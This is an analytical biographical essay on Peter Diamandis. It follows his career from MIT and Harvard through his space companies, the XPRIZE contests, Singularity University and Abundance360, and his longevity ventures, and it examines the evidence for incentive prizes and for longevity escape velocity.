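# Peter Diamandis: his career from MIT and Harvard to XPRIZE, Singularity University and Moonshots

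## Education and space companies: making spaceflight a private business

Peter H. Diamandis (born 1961) is an American entrepreneur best known for founding the XPRIZE Foundation in 1994. The foundation runs contests that pay a large sum to the first team to reach a stated goal. In 2008 he and the futurist Ray Kurzweil founded Singularity University, which teaches executives about emerging technology. He also writes popular books, runs a yearly conference for investors and hosts a podcast, *Moonshots*. He trained in biology, aerospace engineering and medicine but practises none of them. In the New Yorker profile *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, Friend (2025) credits him with about two dozen businesses, many related to space. His work in space came first and led to the prizes.

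### Degrees and dates

Diamandis grew up on Long Island, where his father, an obstetrician, expected him to become a doctor too. He left high school in 1979, spent a year at Hamilton College, then transferred to MIT and earned a bachelor's degree in biology in 1983. He then entered Harvard Medical School through a joint Harvard-MIT programme in health sciences and technology. In 1986 he paused his medical studies and returned to MIT for a master's in aeronautics and astronautics, which he finished in 1988. He then went back to Harvard and received his MD in 1989.

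Published accounts of these degrees disagree. His media kit lists a bachelor's in aerospace engineering. SEDS-USA's *Peter Diamandis*, a page from the student space group he helped to found, lists two undergraduate degrees from MIT, one in molecular genetics and one in aerospace engineering. MIT's own evidence suggests that the aerospace degree was a master's. MIT News' *MIT students propose X-Prizes for health* (2008) lists his degrees as "'83, SM '88 HST '89", which stands for a bachelor's in 1983, a Master of Science in 1988 and the joint medical programme in 1989. This notation omits the subjects and doesn't show whether he earned one or two bachelor's degrees in 1983, but MIT catalogues Diamandis (1988), *The artificial gravity sleeper*, as a master's thesis in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. A biography that he used in 2006, *Dr. Peter H. Diamandis*, also gives molecular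 genetics as his undergraduate subject and aerospace engineering as his graduate one. The media kit's mistake understates his qualifications by listing a master's as a bachelor's.

*Reconsidering Artificial Gravity for Twenty-First Century Space Habitats*, a paper from his student years, lists Diamandis as an MD-PhD candidate at Harvard and MIT. His alumni entry does not include a PhD. Besides his MD, the only doctorate in his 2006 biography is an honorary one from a university he had co-founded.

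The paper and the thesis deal with the same problem. In orbit the body no longer carries its own weight, so bone and muscle waste and the heart and blood vessels adapt to a lighter workload, which leaves a crew weak when they return to gravity. One remedy is to spin the whole spacecraft, but this takes a very large structure. Diamandis proposed spinning only the bed. The sleeper lies with the head near the axis and the feet pointing outwards, and the rotation presses the body towards the feet. The force grows with the distance from the axis and with the square of the spin rate. With the feet two metres out, about 21 turns a minute give the equivalent of Earth's gravity at the feet and half of that one metre out, roughly at the hips. The crew would get their artificial gravity at night and have the day free for work.

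According to Friend, Diamandis barely got through medical school, and the dean offered him the degree on condition that he promise not to practise. Friend names no source, and the most likely one is Diamandis himself, so the story deserves some caution. It is plausible, though, because in his last year at Harvard Diamandis was also managing director of a new university and chief executive of a rocket company.

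### SEDS and the International Space University

Diamandis wanted to go to space himself, and for an American of his age the obvious way was to join NASA. He decided against it. Even if the agency accepted him, he told Friend, he would probably end up a "penguin", an astronaut who never flies. NASA picks very few people, and the number it can fly depends on what Congress will pay for. A business that sold seats, or made money from something in orbit, could carry as many people as would pay.

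This rested on a larger economic belief, which Diamandis says he has held since he was young, that "everything we value on Earth is infinitely available in space". If that is right, companies have a reason to go there whatever governments do. The weak point is "available", because a metal can be plentiful in an asteroid and still cost far more to fetch than to mine in Australia. Most of his space companies ran into some version of this problem.

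In October 1980, as a second-year student newly arrived at MIT, Diamandis founded Students for the Exploration and Development of Space (SEDS). He thought the national space programme was stagnating, and he wrote to the science magazine *Omni* to call on students everywhere to get involved. According to SEDS-USA's biography of him, students at Princeton, Yale and other universities started chapters in response to the letter. But *The Founders*, also from SEDS-USA, lists Scott Scharfman at Princeton and Richard Sorkin at Yale as founders alongside him in 1980. Two years later, Diamandis, Bob Richards and Todd Hawley joined the chapters into a national body at a conference at George Washington University, and Diamandis became its first president. SEDS now has chapters in countries including Canada, Nepal and Nigeria.

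The same three men founded the International Space University in 1987, after a meeting at MIT. It began as an eight-week course that brought together students of all disciplines from around the world to study space. Diamandis was its managing director until 1989. The university now has a campus in Strasbourg, awards master's degrees, and has lasted longer than most of the companies he later started.

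Neither organisation sold anything, but both could supply people for a private space industry. SEDS found students who were impatient with the government's programme, and the university taught engineers, doctors and others to work on the same problem, as they would have to in a company. Richards later became chief executive of Moon Express, a private company that set out to land on the Moon, though he might well have done so without either organisation. Diamandis drew on the network for years.

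### International Microspace

Diamandis started his rocket company in 1989 as Microsat Launch Systems and soon renamed it International Microspace. The company planned a small launcher, Orbital Express, that could put a satellite of about 100 kilograms into low orbit. Bristol Aerospace, a Canadian firm, would manufacture it. To save money, the launcher would borrow from sounding rockets, which are small research rockets that don't reach orbit. GlobalSecurity's *ORBEX* describes an all-solid-fuel design, an August 1991 grant from a science foundation in Alaska, and a proposal to fly from the state's Poker Flat range, which suits launches into polar orbits. A competitor with a similar name then won an injunction against the name "Orbital Express", so the company renamed the rocket Orbex.

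In July 1992 the company gained the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon's missile-defence office, as a customer. Accounts usually value the deal at $100 million. A year later the whole company sold for $250,000. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things.

The contract covered one firm launch, of a satellite called MSTI-4, for $14.7 million. It also gave the Pentagon options on nine more launches, which it could order later at agreed terms or not at all. *ORBEX* gives an estimated price of $10 million to $15 million a launch. At those prices, the first launch and all nine options would have come to between $104.7 million and nearly $150 million. The headline figure is therefore a fair, even modest, estimate of what the Pentagon would have paid if it had taken up every option, but the one launch it had agreed to buy was worth about a seventh of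 that figure.

Even the $14.7 million was revenue, not profit. To earn it, International Microspace had to finish designing a rocket, build it and fly it, with nearly all the spending coming before the flight. The firm launch would make $700,000 if the work cost $14 million, but lose more than $5 million if it cost $20 million, which is not unusual for a new rocket. Anyone who bought the company would take on that loss. By 1993 the company was in severe financial trouble.

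The nine options could in theory have made up for this. If each had earned a profit of $1 million, the total would have been $9 million. A buyer who paid $250,000 for that prospect alone was treating it as roughly a one in thirty-six chance, before counting any debts or a loss on the first flight. The sale price reflected what somebody would pay in 1993 for the right to try to earn the money that the customer might one day spend under the contract.

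The buyer was CTA Incorporated of Rockville, Maryland, and Diamandis stayed for a year as its vice president for commercial space programmes. CTA finished designing a first model. The government then cancelled the contract, and CTA shelved the project because, according to *ORBEX*, there was "a glut of small launchers". No Orbex ever flew, and the options were worth nothing. *The Orbital Express Project of Bristol Aerospace and MicroSat Launch Systems, Inc* (Hughes, 1996) is an 81-page teaching case study of the project.

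International Microspace was meant to show that space could be a private business, but its one big customer was a government office, and when that office lost interest the company had nobody else to sell to. Diamandis was involved in other businesses in these years, including a plan for a ring of ten telephone satellites above the equator and another for broadband from high-flying aircraft. But the failure of the rocket company led most directly to the X Prize, with which he tried to get private rockets built without building one himself.

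### Five later ventures

The companies that followed had more varied aims, and most of them were meant for the public in one way or another.

| Venture | Aim | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Gravity | Sell weightless flights in a Boeing 727 | Founded 1994 | More than 15,000 passengers by 2017; Space Adventures bought it in 2008 |
| Space Adventures | Arrange private trips to orbit | Founded 1998 | Four customers had flown to the International Space Station by 2006 |
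| BlastOff | Land a private rover on the Moon as online entertainment | 1999–2001 | Lost its funding and closed |
| Rocket Racing League | Race rocket planes before a crowd | Founded 2005 | Closed without holding a racing season |
| Planetary Resources | Find and prospect asteroids near Earth | 2012–2018 | Ran into financial trouble; ConsenSys, a blockchain company, took over its staff |

Two of the five found paying customers. Zero Gravity, which Diamandis founded with the former astronaut Byron Lichtenberg and the engineer Ray Cronise, sells short periods of weightlessness aboard an aircraft. The pilot flies a series of arcs, and over the top of each one the cabin and passengers fall together, so the passengers float for about twenty seconds. Tourists pay for the flights, and NASA paid to use them for research. The company didn't have to develop a new vehicle because it used an ordinary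 airliner with a modified interior.

Space Adventures had even less to build. Russia needed money and had spare seats on its Soyuz capsules, and the company found people rich enough to buy them. Diamandis's role is a little unclear. His 2006 biography lists him as a co-founder, while in other accounts he provided some of the first money. Friend calls him, as of 2005, "a glorified travel agent for space tourists", which is a fair account of why the business worked, since it could sell spaceflights without owning a spacecraft. He was doing this work when he read Kurzweil and began to turn away from space.

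BlastOff, the Rocket Racing League and Planetary Resources all had to produce something new before they could earn much. Diamandis put BlastOff's start-up cost at around $5 million for servers, bandwidth and software. The rover and the rocket to carry it would have cost extra. The racing league needed a fleet of rocket planes and pilots before it could sell tickets for a season.

Planetary Resources faced the longest wait for revenue of Diamandis's space companies. He announced it in April 2012 with Eric Anderson, his colleague from Space Adventures, four years after he had supposedly left space for Singularity University. It was the company closest to his old belief about the riches beyond Earth. To make money from mining, though, it had to find a suitable asteroid, reach it, extract something and deliver it to a buyer. Investors had to fund everything until then, and they stopped before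 the company got past the early stages. This suggests that the value lay too far in the future for the kind of money the company could raise, though asteroids may still hold valuable material.

Five companies are a small sample, and bad timing explains some of the failures. BlastOff was looking for money just as investors were abandoning internet companies. A space company can also build first and sell later, as SpaceX did, but SpaceX had its founder's fortune to get it through three failed launches and NASA as a large early customer. Diamandis had no such fortune, and his ventures did best when someone else had already paid for the vehicle.

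Space Adventures and Zero Gravity showed that private customers would pay to experience weightlessness, and that a few would pay a great deal to do so in orbit. But neither company gave them a private way to get there. Space Adventures' customers rode a Russian state spacecraft to a space station that governments had built, and Zero Gravity's passengers never left the atmosphere.

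## The incentive prize: how XPRIZE works and what it has achieved

Diamandis got round this problem by offering money for a private spacecraft and paying only after somebody had flown one. This kind of offer is called an incentive prize or inducement prize. If nobody reaches the goal, the sponsor keeps the money. The XPRIZE Foundation started with spaceflight and has since run contests on subjects from car design to ageing.

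### Who loses if the work fails

Incentive prizes differ from other ways of paying for research mainly in who loses money when the research fails. If a laboratory spends $1 million trying to build a better battery and gets nowhere, the funder loses the money under a grant, while the laboratory loses it if it was competing for a prize. A purchase contract falls in between, because the supplier often bears part of the loss but knows it has a customer if it delivers, as International Microspace did with the Pentagon. An award such as the Nobel Prize carries no such risk, since the work has already succeeded. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) calls these recognition prizes, to distinguish them from inducement prizes.

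Unlike contractors, prize entrants can also reach the goal and still earn nothing because a rival reached it first.

Incentive prizes suit sponsors because, as Diamandis (2009) writes in *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs*, "You only pay the winner." Sponsors also don't have to guess which team or design to back. Diamandis would like prizes to make up a tenth of all philanthropic giving and a tenth of all research grants. But teams get the money only after they win, so a team without savings or a rich backer may be unable to enter. Sponsors also give up control over what they get. Kay (2011) points out in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* that they can't predict who will enter or what kind of solution will win.

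### Lindbergh and the Orteig Prize

Diamandis got the idea for XPRIZE from *The Spirit of St. Louis*, Charles Lindbergh's account of his 1927 flight across the Atlantic. He learned from the book that Lindbergh was competing for $25,000, which the New York hotelier Raymond Orteig had offered in 1919 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. In an interview published as Stanford eCorner's *Bluffing Millions in Financial Backing* (2008), Diamandis recalls adding up the competitors' spending in the margins of the book and getting $400,000, sixteen times the prize. He calls this ratio leverage, and claims that a well-designed prize produces between 10 to 1 and 40 to 1.

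Leverage is a measure of cost, though Diamandis presents it as a benefit. Much of the $400,000 went on aircraft that never reached Paris, including $100,000 spent by the polar aviator Richard Byrd, who crashed. The losers' spending is a cost to society, even if the sponsor can ignore it, because the money and engineers could have been used elsewhere. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a research review by the prize organiser Challenge Works (2026), covers this objection. In a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, rivals who duplicate one another's work can together spend more than the winning solution is worth.

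The competitors also bore a risk of death that Orteig did not. Six men died in three crashes while trying to win his prize, a figure Diamandis gives in an appendix.

Diamandis believes the result was worth it. He says the number of air passengers in the United States rose thirtyfold within eighteen months of Lindbergh's flight. But Congress had opened airmail to private carriers in 1925, so the industry was already growing, and nobody can say how much of the rise Lindbergh caused. The historian Khan warns in *Inventing Prizes* that the famous stories advocates tell about prizes are "potentially misleading case studies".

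### The Ansari X Prize

The contest that Diamandis modelled on Orteig's offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable three-person spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The two-week limit ruled out any craft that needed rebuilding after each flight, and the three seats ensured room for paying passengers. Space is commonly defined as beginning at 100 kilometres, and reaching that height is far easier than reaching orbit. Diamandis says orbit takes fifty times as much energy, but basic physics gives a figure nearer thirty, since lifting a kilogram to 100 kilometres takes about one megajoule and putting it into low orbit takes about 32. Either way, he is probably right that a prize for reaching orbit would have gone unclaimed.

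Diamandis announced the prize on 18 May 1996 under the Gateway Arch in St. Louis, with twenty astronauts and the head of NASA on stage. He had no teams and had not raised the $10 million purse. He told Stanford eCorner that nobody asked about the money. Diamandis calls this launching "above the line of super credibility", by which he means that impressive endorsers make people believe in an idea, and their belief helps make it real. It worked, but teams began spending their own money to compete for a purse that was still unfunded. Kay advises government agencies to secure the purse before they announce anything.

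Diamandis then approached hundreds of possible sponsors. According to strategy+business' *Peter Diamandis's excellent adventure*, a review of Julian Guthrie's book about the prize, Jeff Bezos liked the idea but didn't pay, and Richard Branson said no. The bank First USA agreed to fund half the purse through a credit-card deal, but with a time limit. For the rest, Diamandis turned to "hole-in-one" insurance. Golf tournament organisers buy this when they offer a car for a hole in one, paying a premium so that the insurer covers the car if somebody wins it. Accounts differ on whether the policy covered half the X Prize or all of it. The most likely explanation, given in New York Journal of Books' *How to Make a Spaceship*, is that insurance later replaced the bank's share too.

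An insurer prices such a policy by multiplying the prize by the estimated chance that someone will win, then adding something for expenses and profit. For a $10 million prize with a one in ten chance of a winner, the starting point is $1 million. The insurers asked large aerospace companies for advice. According to Diamandis, Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop Grumman all said they wouldn't compete, and the insurers concluded that nobody could win. Marginal Revolution's *Funding the X-Prize* (2007) has a similar story from Tom Vander Ark, then the foundation's president, who said the premium was very low as a result.

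The known insurance payments don't look very low. Diamandis paid $50,000 a month, and strategy+business adds a single payment of $1.3 million. The full premium is secret, but he has put it in the low millions and mentioned $3 million as money he didn't have. Two years of monthly payments plus the single payment would total $2.5 million. At that price, an insurer would break even on a $10 million policy, before expenses, if the chance of a winner were one in four. Either the insurers thought a win was more likely than the story suggests, or they charged a lot extra for a risk they didn't know how to judge.

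The insurers had also asked the wrong people. One of the organisers told Kay that they had deliberately set the purse too low to tempt big aerospace firms, so Boeing's lack of interest showed very little about whether a small company could win. The aircraft designer Burt Rutan had been on stage in St. Louis, and when the insurers realised they were betting against him, they tried to renegotiate.

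The policy ran out on 1 January 2005, and if Diamandis missed a monthly payment, he would lose both the cover and everything he had paid. He raised the money $50,000 at a time. Then he read about Anousheh Ansari, an engineer who had just sold her telecoms company and wanted to fly into space. She and her family paid the rest of the premium, and the contest became the Ansari X Prize. She is now the foundation's chief executive.

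Insurance moved the risk of a payout from Diamandis's backers to the insurers. The backers paid whether or not anyone won, so they lost the advantage of paying only for success, but they could offer a purse several times larger than the sum they had raised. The insurers received a premium of about $3 million and ended up funding about $7 million of the prize.

### SpaceShipOne and what followed

Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered. Kay found that only three made any kind of test flight, and only one tried to win: Rutan's company, Scaled Composites, with money from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. A carrier aircraft took the company's rocket plane, SpaceShipOne, up to about 13 kilometres and released it. The pilot then fired the engine and climbed steeply. For the descent he tilted the rear of the wings upwards, so that the craft fell slowly and stably, like a shuttlecock.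 Mike Melvill made the first qualifying flight on 29 September 2004. Brian Binnie won the prize on 4 October by reaching 112 kilometres, three months before the policy expired. Each pilot flew with ballast in place of the two passengers.

Allen spent about $25 million according to strategy+business, while Kay puts Scaled's costs at about $30 million. The $10 million prize therefore covered between a third and two-fifths of the cost. Total spending by all the teams is usually estimated at over $100 million, which gives the 10 to 1 ratio that XPRIZE often quotes. If that estimate is correct, the 25 losing teams together spent at least $70 million. Of those teams, 23 never flew anything.

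Allen could afford a loss, but he also had something to sell. Air & Space Magazine's *Go Ballistic* reported that in September 2004, before SpaceShipOne had won, Branson promised Rutan $100 million to build a larger version for his new company, Virgin Galactic. The prize also led the US aviation regulator to give Scaled the world's first licence for a suborbital manned rocket flight, which set a precedent for later companies.

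Space tourism came much more slowly than Diamandis had hoped. A test flight of Branson's SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, killing a pilot. Virgin Galactic didn't carry its first tourists until August 2023, nearly nineteen years after the prize, and SpaceShipTwo never reached the 100 kilometres the X Prize required. Blue Origin, which Bezos founded in 2000 and funded himself, started carrying passengers in 2021. The prize showed that a small private company could build a crewed spacecraft, but the industry it was supposed to start took another two decades and far more than $10 million. strategy+business also criticizes Diamandis and his allies for portraying government as the obstacle, when private spaceflight depended on decades of NASA's work.

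### Later prizes

The Google Lunar XPRIZE, which the foundation announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first private team to land a rover on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back pictures. Further awards brought the total to $30 million. The foundation extended the deadline several times, then announced in January 2018 that no team would launch by the final date of 31 March, so the main prize went unclaimed. Bob Richards, who co-founded SEDS with Diamandis, led Moon Express, one of the five finalists.

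Reaching the Moon cost too much for a $20 million prize to make much difference, and there was no obvious customer afterwards. When a private lander made a soft landing in February 2024, it was flying under a NASA contract that paid the company to deliver instruments. The contract provided a definite customer and money before the landing, which the prize had not.

In 2006 the foundation offered the $10 million Archon Genomics XPRIZE to the first team that could sequence 100 human genomes quickly, accurately and cheaply. It cancelled the contest in August 2013, two weeks before the start. The foundation's chief executive explained that companies could by then sequence a genome in a few days for less than $5,000 and were closing in on the target without the prize. Drug companies, hospitals and researchers all wanted cheap sequencing, so whoever achieved it first stood to earn far more than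 $10 million. The contest didn't fit Diamandis's own guidelines, which recommend prizes for problems that the market has neglected.

Carbon removal fits those guidelines better. Few people will pay to have carbon dioxide taken out of the air, and MIT News makes the general case that a prize can draw inventors to problems like emissions, which the market doesn't price properly. Elon Musk's foundation put up $100 million for the competition in 2021, and in 2025 the grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on small farms in India. The rock reacts with rainwater and carbon dioxide, storing the carbon as bicarbonate, and also improves the soil.

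Teams in the final had to remove 1,000 tonnes in a year. The contest's long-term aim was ten billion tonnes a year by 2050, ten million times as much. The prize paid for a convincing demonstration, but Mati still needs buyers for every further tonne it removes.

This contest had no simple test for choosing a winner. Judges had to compare methods as different as rock dust and buried waste, and they had to believe the measurements. Such judging can go badly, as it did in 2024, when the judges of an XPRIZE for meat and fish substitutes decided that none of the six finalists had reached the minimum score, and the finalists publicly disputed the criteria.

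### What studies of prizes have found

None of these cases shows what would have happened without a prize. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Williams calls this the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes and describes the body of evidence as very small. A 2022 review by the research group Rethink Priorities also found little quantitative evidence that prizes increase innovation.

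Kay studied the Ansari X Prize and a later NASA contest for rocket-powered landers, using documents, questionnaires and interviews. According to Challenge Works, he concluded that the Ansari prize sped up work already under way, while the lander contest started work in a field where nobody had been active. In both cases, many teams cared more about publicity and credibility than about the cash. Kay's study is the most direct evidence on Diamandis's first prize, and it is fairly favourable. But people who have spent years on a contest may overrate its influence, and Kay had no similar industry without a prize for comparison.

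The best evidence that prizes encourage invention comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England's farm machinery competitions. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas matched 15,032 inventions entered between 1839 and 1939 with British patents. The society rotated some of its prizes among types of machine on a fixed schedule, so those prizes didn't just follow existing fashions. Doubling the number of awards brought in 33 per cent more entrants, and patenting also rose. Medals had more effect than money, apparently because manufacturers could advertise with them. That supports Diamandis's emphasis on fame, but raises the question of whether XPRIZE needs such large purses. Diamandis argues that it takes $10 million to get the media's attention.

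Challenge Works summarises two other studies relevant to contest design. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani analysed 9,661 software competitions and found that extra entrants lowered the average effort, because each contestant had less chance of winning. But on hard problems that drew on several fields, the best entry improved because more people were trying different approaches. In a randomised experiment by Graff Zivin and Lyons, some contestants competed for a single $15,000 prize and others for the same sum split among the top ten. The single prize produced more original ideas, but no more entries and no higher quality overall. Both results are consistent with the design of the original X Prize, which had open entry and one winner. However, writing software costs far less than building a spacecraft, so losing a software contest carries less financial risk.

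The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for practical cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. Three teams shared the purse in 2010, but none of their vehicles became a mass-market car. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) compares the contest with accounts of prizes in economic theory and policy documents. In theory, the goal is given and the reward is the whole incentive. In practice, the organisers had to decide what counted as a practical car, work out how to test it fairly, and manage a long contest. A second case study of the prize, described on the legal blog Balkinization in 2014, also concentrates on these problems of governance.

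This evidence is reasonable support for using prizes when the goal is clear but how to reach it isn't. It's nowhere near enough to justify moving a tenth of all research grant money into prizes.

### XPRIZE Healthspan

The foundation's most difficult contest is XPRIZE Healthspan, a seven-year, $101 million competition that it launched in 2023. Healthspan is the number of years a person lives in good health. Published accounts of the rules differ, but according to XPRIZE's *20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging*, a treatment must restore muscle, cognitive and immune function by at least ten years, with a target of twenty, in people aged 50 to 90 within a year. Roughly, a 70-year-old would have to perform like a typical 60-year-old, or ideally like a 50-year-old.

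An ageing clock, which estimates a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA, would make the contest easier to run because a blood sample would give each patient a single number. But a treatment could change that number without making anyone healthier, or improve people's health without changing it.

Recent research supports XPRIZE's decision to test function instead of relying on aging clocks. In August 2026, Sehgal, Borrus and Higgins-Chen published an analysis that applied the same 16 clocks to 51 studies of treatments. Nexithon Technologies' *51 Trials, 16 Aging Clocks, and the $101M Measurement Gap* (2026) reports that clocks designed to predict a person's age in years responded only occasionally. Those designed to predict death did better and agreed with one another. But gastric bypass surgery clearly improved a metabolic score without changing the readings of any of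 the general clocks.

Improvements in function can also be hard to attribute to a treatment. People do better on a memory test the second time they take it, and strength training helps most older people whatever drug they are on. Several teams combine drugs with exercise, so their trials will need good control groups. A one-year trial can show that people have become stronger and sharper, but not how many more healthy years they will have.

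Hu (2026) reports in *“健康寿命”竞赛青睐哪些长寿方案*, a Chinese newspaper report, that over 600 teams entered the competition, though Park (2026), in *Which Anti-Aging Ideas Actually Work?*, puts the number of applicants at nearly 200. In May 2025 XPRIZE chose 100 semifinalists and gave the top 40 of them $250,000 each. Fortune (2025) reported that XPRIZE then planned to pick ten finalists in July 2026. On 11 August 2026 it named twenty finalists and gave ten of them $1 million each. If Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani's result applies here, keeping more teams makes sense because nobody yet knows which approach to ageing will work.

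These early payments add up to $20 million, about a fifth of the purse, and the teams keep them even if their treatments fail. In that respect, XPRIZE Healthspan works like a grant programme. The original model would have suited it poorly, since few university laboratories could pay for a year-long clinical trial on the chance of a prize in 2030.

A panel of 15 judges chose the ten winners. Jamie Justice, who runs the competition, stayed out of the room because she knew the teams and, as she told Park, "my face shows everything". Independent judging is especially important because Diamandis, the foundation's executive chairman, has investments in longevity companies.

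The evidence behind the leading entries is still thin. AgelessRx, an American company, combines several drugs and supplements with strength training. After a three-month test on 18 people, it reported that their biological age had fallen by about two years, but XPRIZE's rules don't count that kind of result. Time Traveler, a Japanese start-up, gave 40 people a daily pill of tiny particles from parsley cells and saw lower inflammation. Longeveron has a more relevant result for its stem-cell treatment. After nine months, treated patients could walk 63 metres further in six minutes than the control group, which is an improvement in function, but in only one of the three areas the prize covers.

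As of December 2026, the finalists are starting the main trials, which run until 2029. The University of Utah is coordinating the data, and the University of California San Diego is handling the shared laboratory work, so that every team faces the same tests. XPRIZE plans to award up to $81 million in 2030.

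## Exponential technology and longevity: Singularity University, Abundance360 and the health companies

Diamandis became interested in ageing through computing. In 2005, while still selling trips to orbit, he read Ray Kurzweil's new book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep doubling and medicine to speed up with it, so that ageing would slow dramatically by 2029. He thought human intelligence would merge with far greater machine intelligence in 2045, a moment he called the Singularity. Diamandis described his reaction to Friend: "I have to stop all this linear shit in the space business."

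Another reason was that private spaceflight was moving so slowly that he would have to live much longer to see the stars, he says in *Stay Healthy, Anti-Aging Tech is Coming*, an interview with the longevity news site Lifespan.io.

### What doubling does

Diamandis and Kurzweil call a technology exponential if its performance per dollar keeps doubling at a roughly steady interval. For example, two machines might each do one unit of work per dollar today. If the first gains a unit every two years and the second doubles every two years, both will do two units per dollar after two years. After ten years the first will do six and the second 32, and after twenty years the first will do 11 and the second 1,024.

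Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on the doubling time. If doubling takes three years instead of two, the twenty-year figure drops from 1,024 to about 100. The doubling may also stop. And work per dollar is only an input, so reading genomes a thousand times more cheaply doesn't mean curing a thousand times as many people.

### Singularity University

Diamandis and Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008, and Kurzweil announced it at a TED conference the next year. It began as a nonprofit at NASA's Ames research centre in California, with Diamandis as its first chairman. Its main course was a ten-week summer programme for people who wanted to apply new technology to global problems. Google gave $1.5 million a year, and other sponsors included Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech. It has never been accredited as a university.

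By 2013 Singularity University had become a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. It raised $32 million from investors in 2018. In an investigation published that February, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Google had stopped its annual grant to the university and that some of the teaching staff disliked the new emphasis on profit. The magazine also reported allegations of theft, of discrimination, and of sexual misconduct by a teacher towards a student.

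The chief executive, Rob Nail, replied two days later in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018), writing that many of the accusations concerned the old nonprofit and people who had since left. He said outside audits had repeatedly found the company's employment practices compliant. He also said Google had reduced its support for the summer programme because Singularity had already decided to postpone and redesign it, and that 14 people had lost their jobs because of that decision. He disputed the order of events more than the events themselves, and he didn't say the older accusations were false.

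In November 2019 Nail left and the company announced more staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. The company had moved out of the NASA site that year.

Singularity Weblog's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* faults the whole model, arguing that the organisation mostly fed its own growth, while Khan Academy and Wikipedia educated more people for the money with much less hype. The comparison is fair if Singularity sells lessons, but its customers were probably paying at least as much to meet one another as to learn, and a free website can't offer that. Today Singularity runs five-day courses for executives, holds summits in countries such as Spain, Brazil and India, and owns Diamandis's annual conference.

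### Abundance360

Diamandis started that conference, Abundance360, in 2013. Friend writes that Diamandis had grown frustrated with Singularity University, which he had co-founded, and set up something so similar that Singularity was "all but forced" to buy it. Friend doesn't give a price or a date for the sale, but Singularity owned the conference by the autumn of 2020.

Members pay for a year-round programme that ends in a summit of several days near Los Angeles. The fee was about $30,000 in 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Can money conquer death?* (2024) gives a range of $23,500 to $45,000, and by 2025 the top price had reached $50,000. In a normal year the event draws about 400 entrepreneurs and executives, which would bring in about $12 million at the 2021 fee. Singularity University's *2026 Abundance Summit* (2026) lists talks by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and by the chief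 executives of Uber and several robot makers.

Joe Polish, a marketing expert who helped to launch it, told Friend that fear drives attendance as much as optimism does. Members worry that AI or a longevity treatment will leave them behind. Diamandis also leads a five-day Platinum Trip twice a year, which costs $70,000 per person, to meet longevity scientists and invest in their companies.

### Longevity escape velocity

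Much of what he tells these audiences depends on longevity escape velocity, an idea that the biological theorist Aubrey de Grey named in 2004. It is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Suppose a woman of 65 can expect to live another 20 years. Without medical progress, she would have roughly 19 left a year later. If medicine adds three months during that year, she has 19 years and three months left; if it adds fifteen months, she has 20 years and three months, more than when she started. At that pace she would have 22 and a half years left at 75.

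Medicine has never come close to this. Life expectancy at birth has roughly doubled since 1900, to about 73 worldwide, an average gain of three and a half months per year. Much of that came from preventing deaths among babies and children, which doesn't lengthen the life of a 65-year-old. The consultancy Deloitte, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, found that the gains had largely levelled off over the past 30 years, a period in which a technology that doubled every two years would have improved more than 30,000-fold.

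Diamandis thinks AI will be decisive in extending human life. The body has about forty trillion cells, each running a billion or more chemical reactions a second, and he says no human can understand that complexity but AI might. He told Lifespan.io that programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of molecules and how they interact, will lead to models of a whole cell, then of tissues and organs. Researchers could then work out how to slow ageing and reverse it. He cites Kurzweil's forecast that escape velocity will arrive by the end of 2030, and the more cautious guess of the mid-2030s from the geneticists George Church and David Sinclair.

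Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, accepts that the tools are improving exponentially, but he told Friend that "the biological problems to solve also get exponentially harder as you go deeper". If AI doubled the research that a dollar buys every two years, but each extra year of life took twice as much research as the one before, medicine would add one year of life every two years, indefinitely. That would be a large gain, but only half the rate that escape velocity requires. Diamandis could be right if the difficulty grows more slowly, but nobody knows how fast it grows.

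Past forecasts support Verdin's view. In the 1990s, after researchers found a single mutation that doubled a worm's lifespan, the biologist Gordon Lithgow predicted on a bar napkin that mammals' lifespans would double within five years. His colleague Simon Melov expected even more. Melov now says the big breakthroughs have stayed five to ten years away ever since. Neither man had today's AI, but even with a perfect model of the cell, doctors would still need to test treatments on people, and it takes years to find out whether someone lives longer.

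De Grey's objection is more surprising, since he believes in escape velocity and first suggested a longevity prize to Diamandis. He told Friend that a treatment must delay every pathway of ageing to lengthen life. Someone who slowed nine-tenths of them would still die of the rest, "probably right on schedule". He doubts that XPRIZE Healthspan's tests cover enough pathways to show much about lifespan. Treating one pathway can also make another worse. The drug rapamycin, which Diamandis has taken, suppresses worn-out cells that cause inflammation, but the process that produces those cells also helps to block tumours.

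Diamandis admits more uncertainty than his speeches suggest. "We don't really understand the biology of aging yet," he told Friend. He also said he would count it as a failure if everyone didn't gain twenty to thirty healthy years within the next twenty-five. That is about one healthy year gained per calendar year, roughly escape velocity, but with a deadline of 2050.

### The health companies

His first big longevity company was Human Longevity, which he started around 2013 with the geneticist Craig Venter and the doctor Robert Hariri. It combined genome sequencing with body scans to look for early signs of disease. Venter left in 2018. Hariri also founded Celularity, with Diamandis as co-founder and vice chairman. Celularity develops treatments from the cells of donated placentas and has traded on Nasdaq since 2021.

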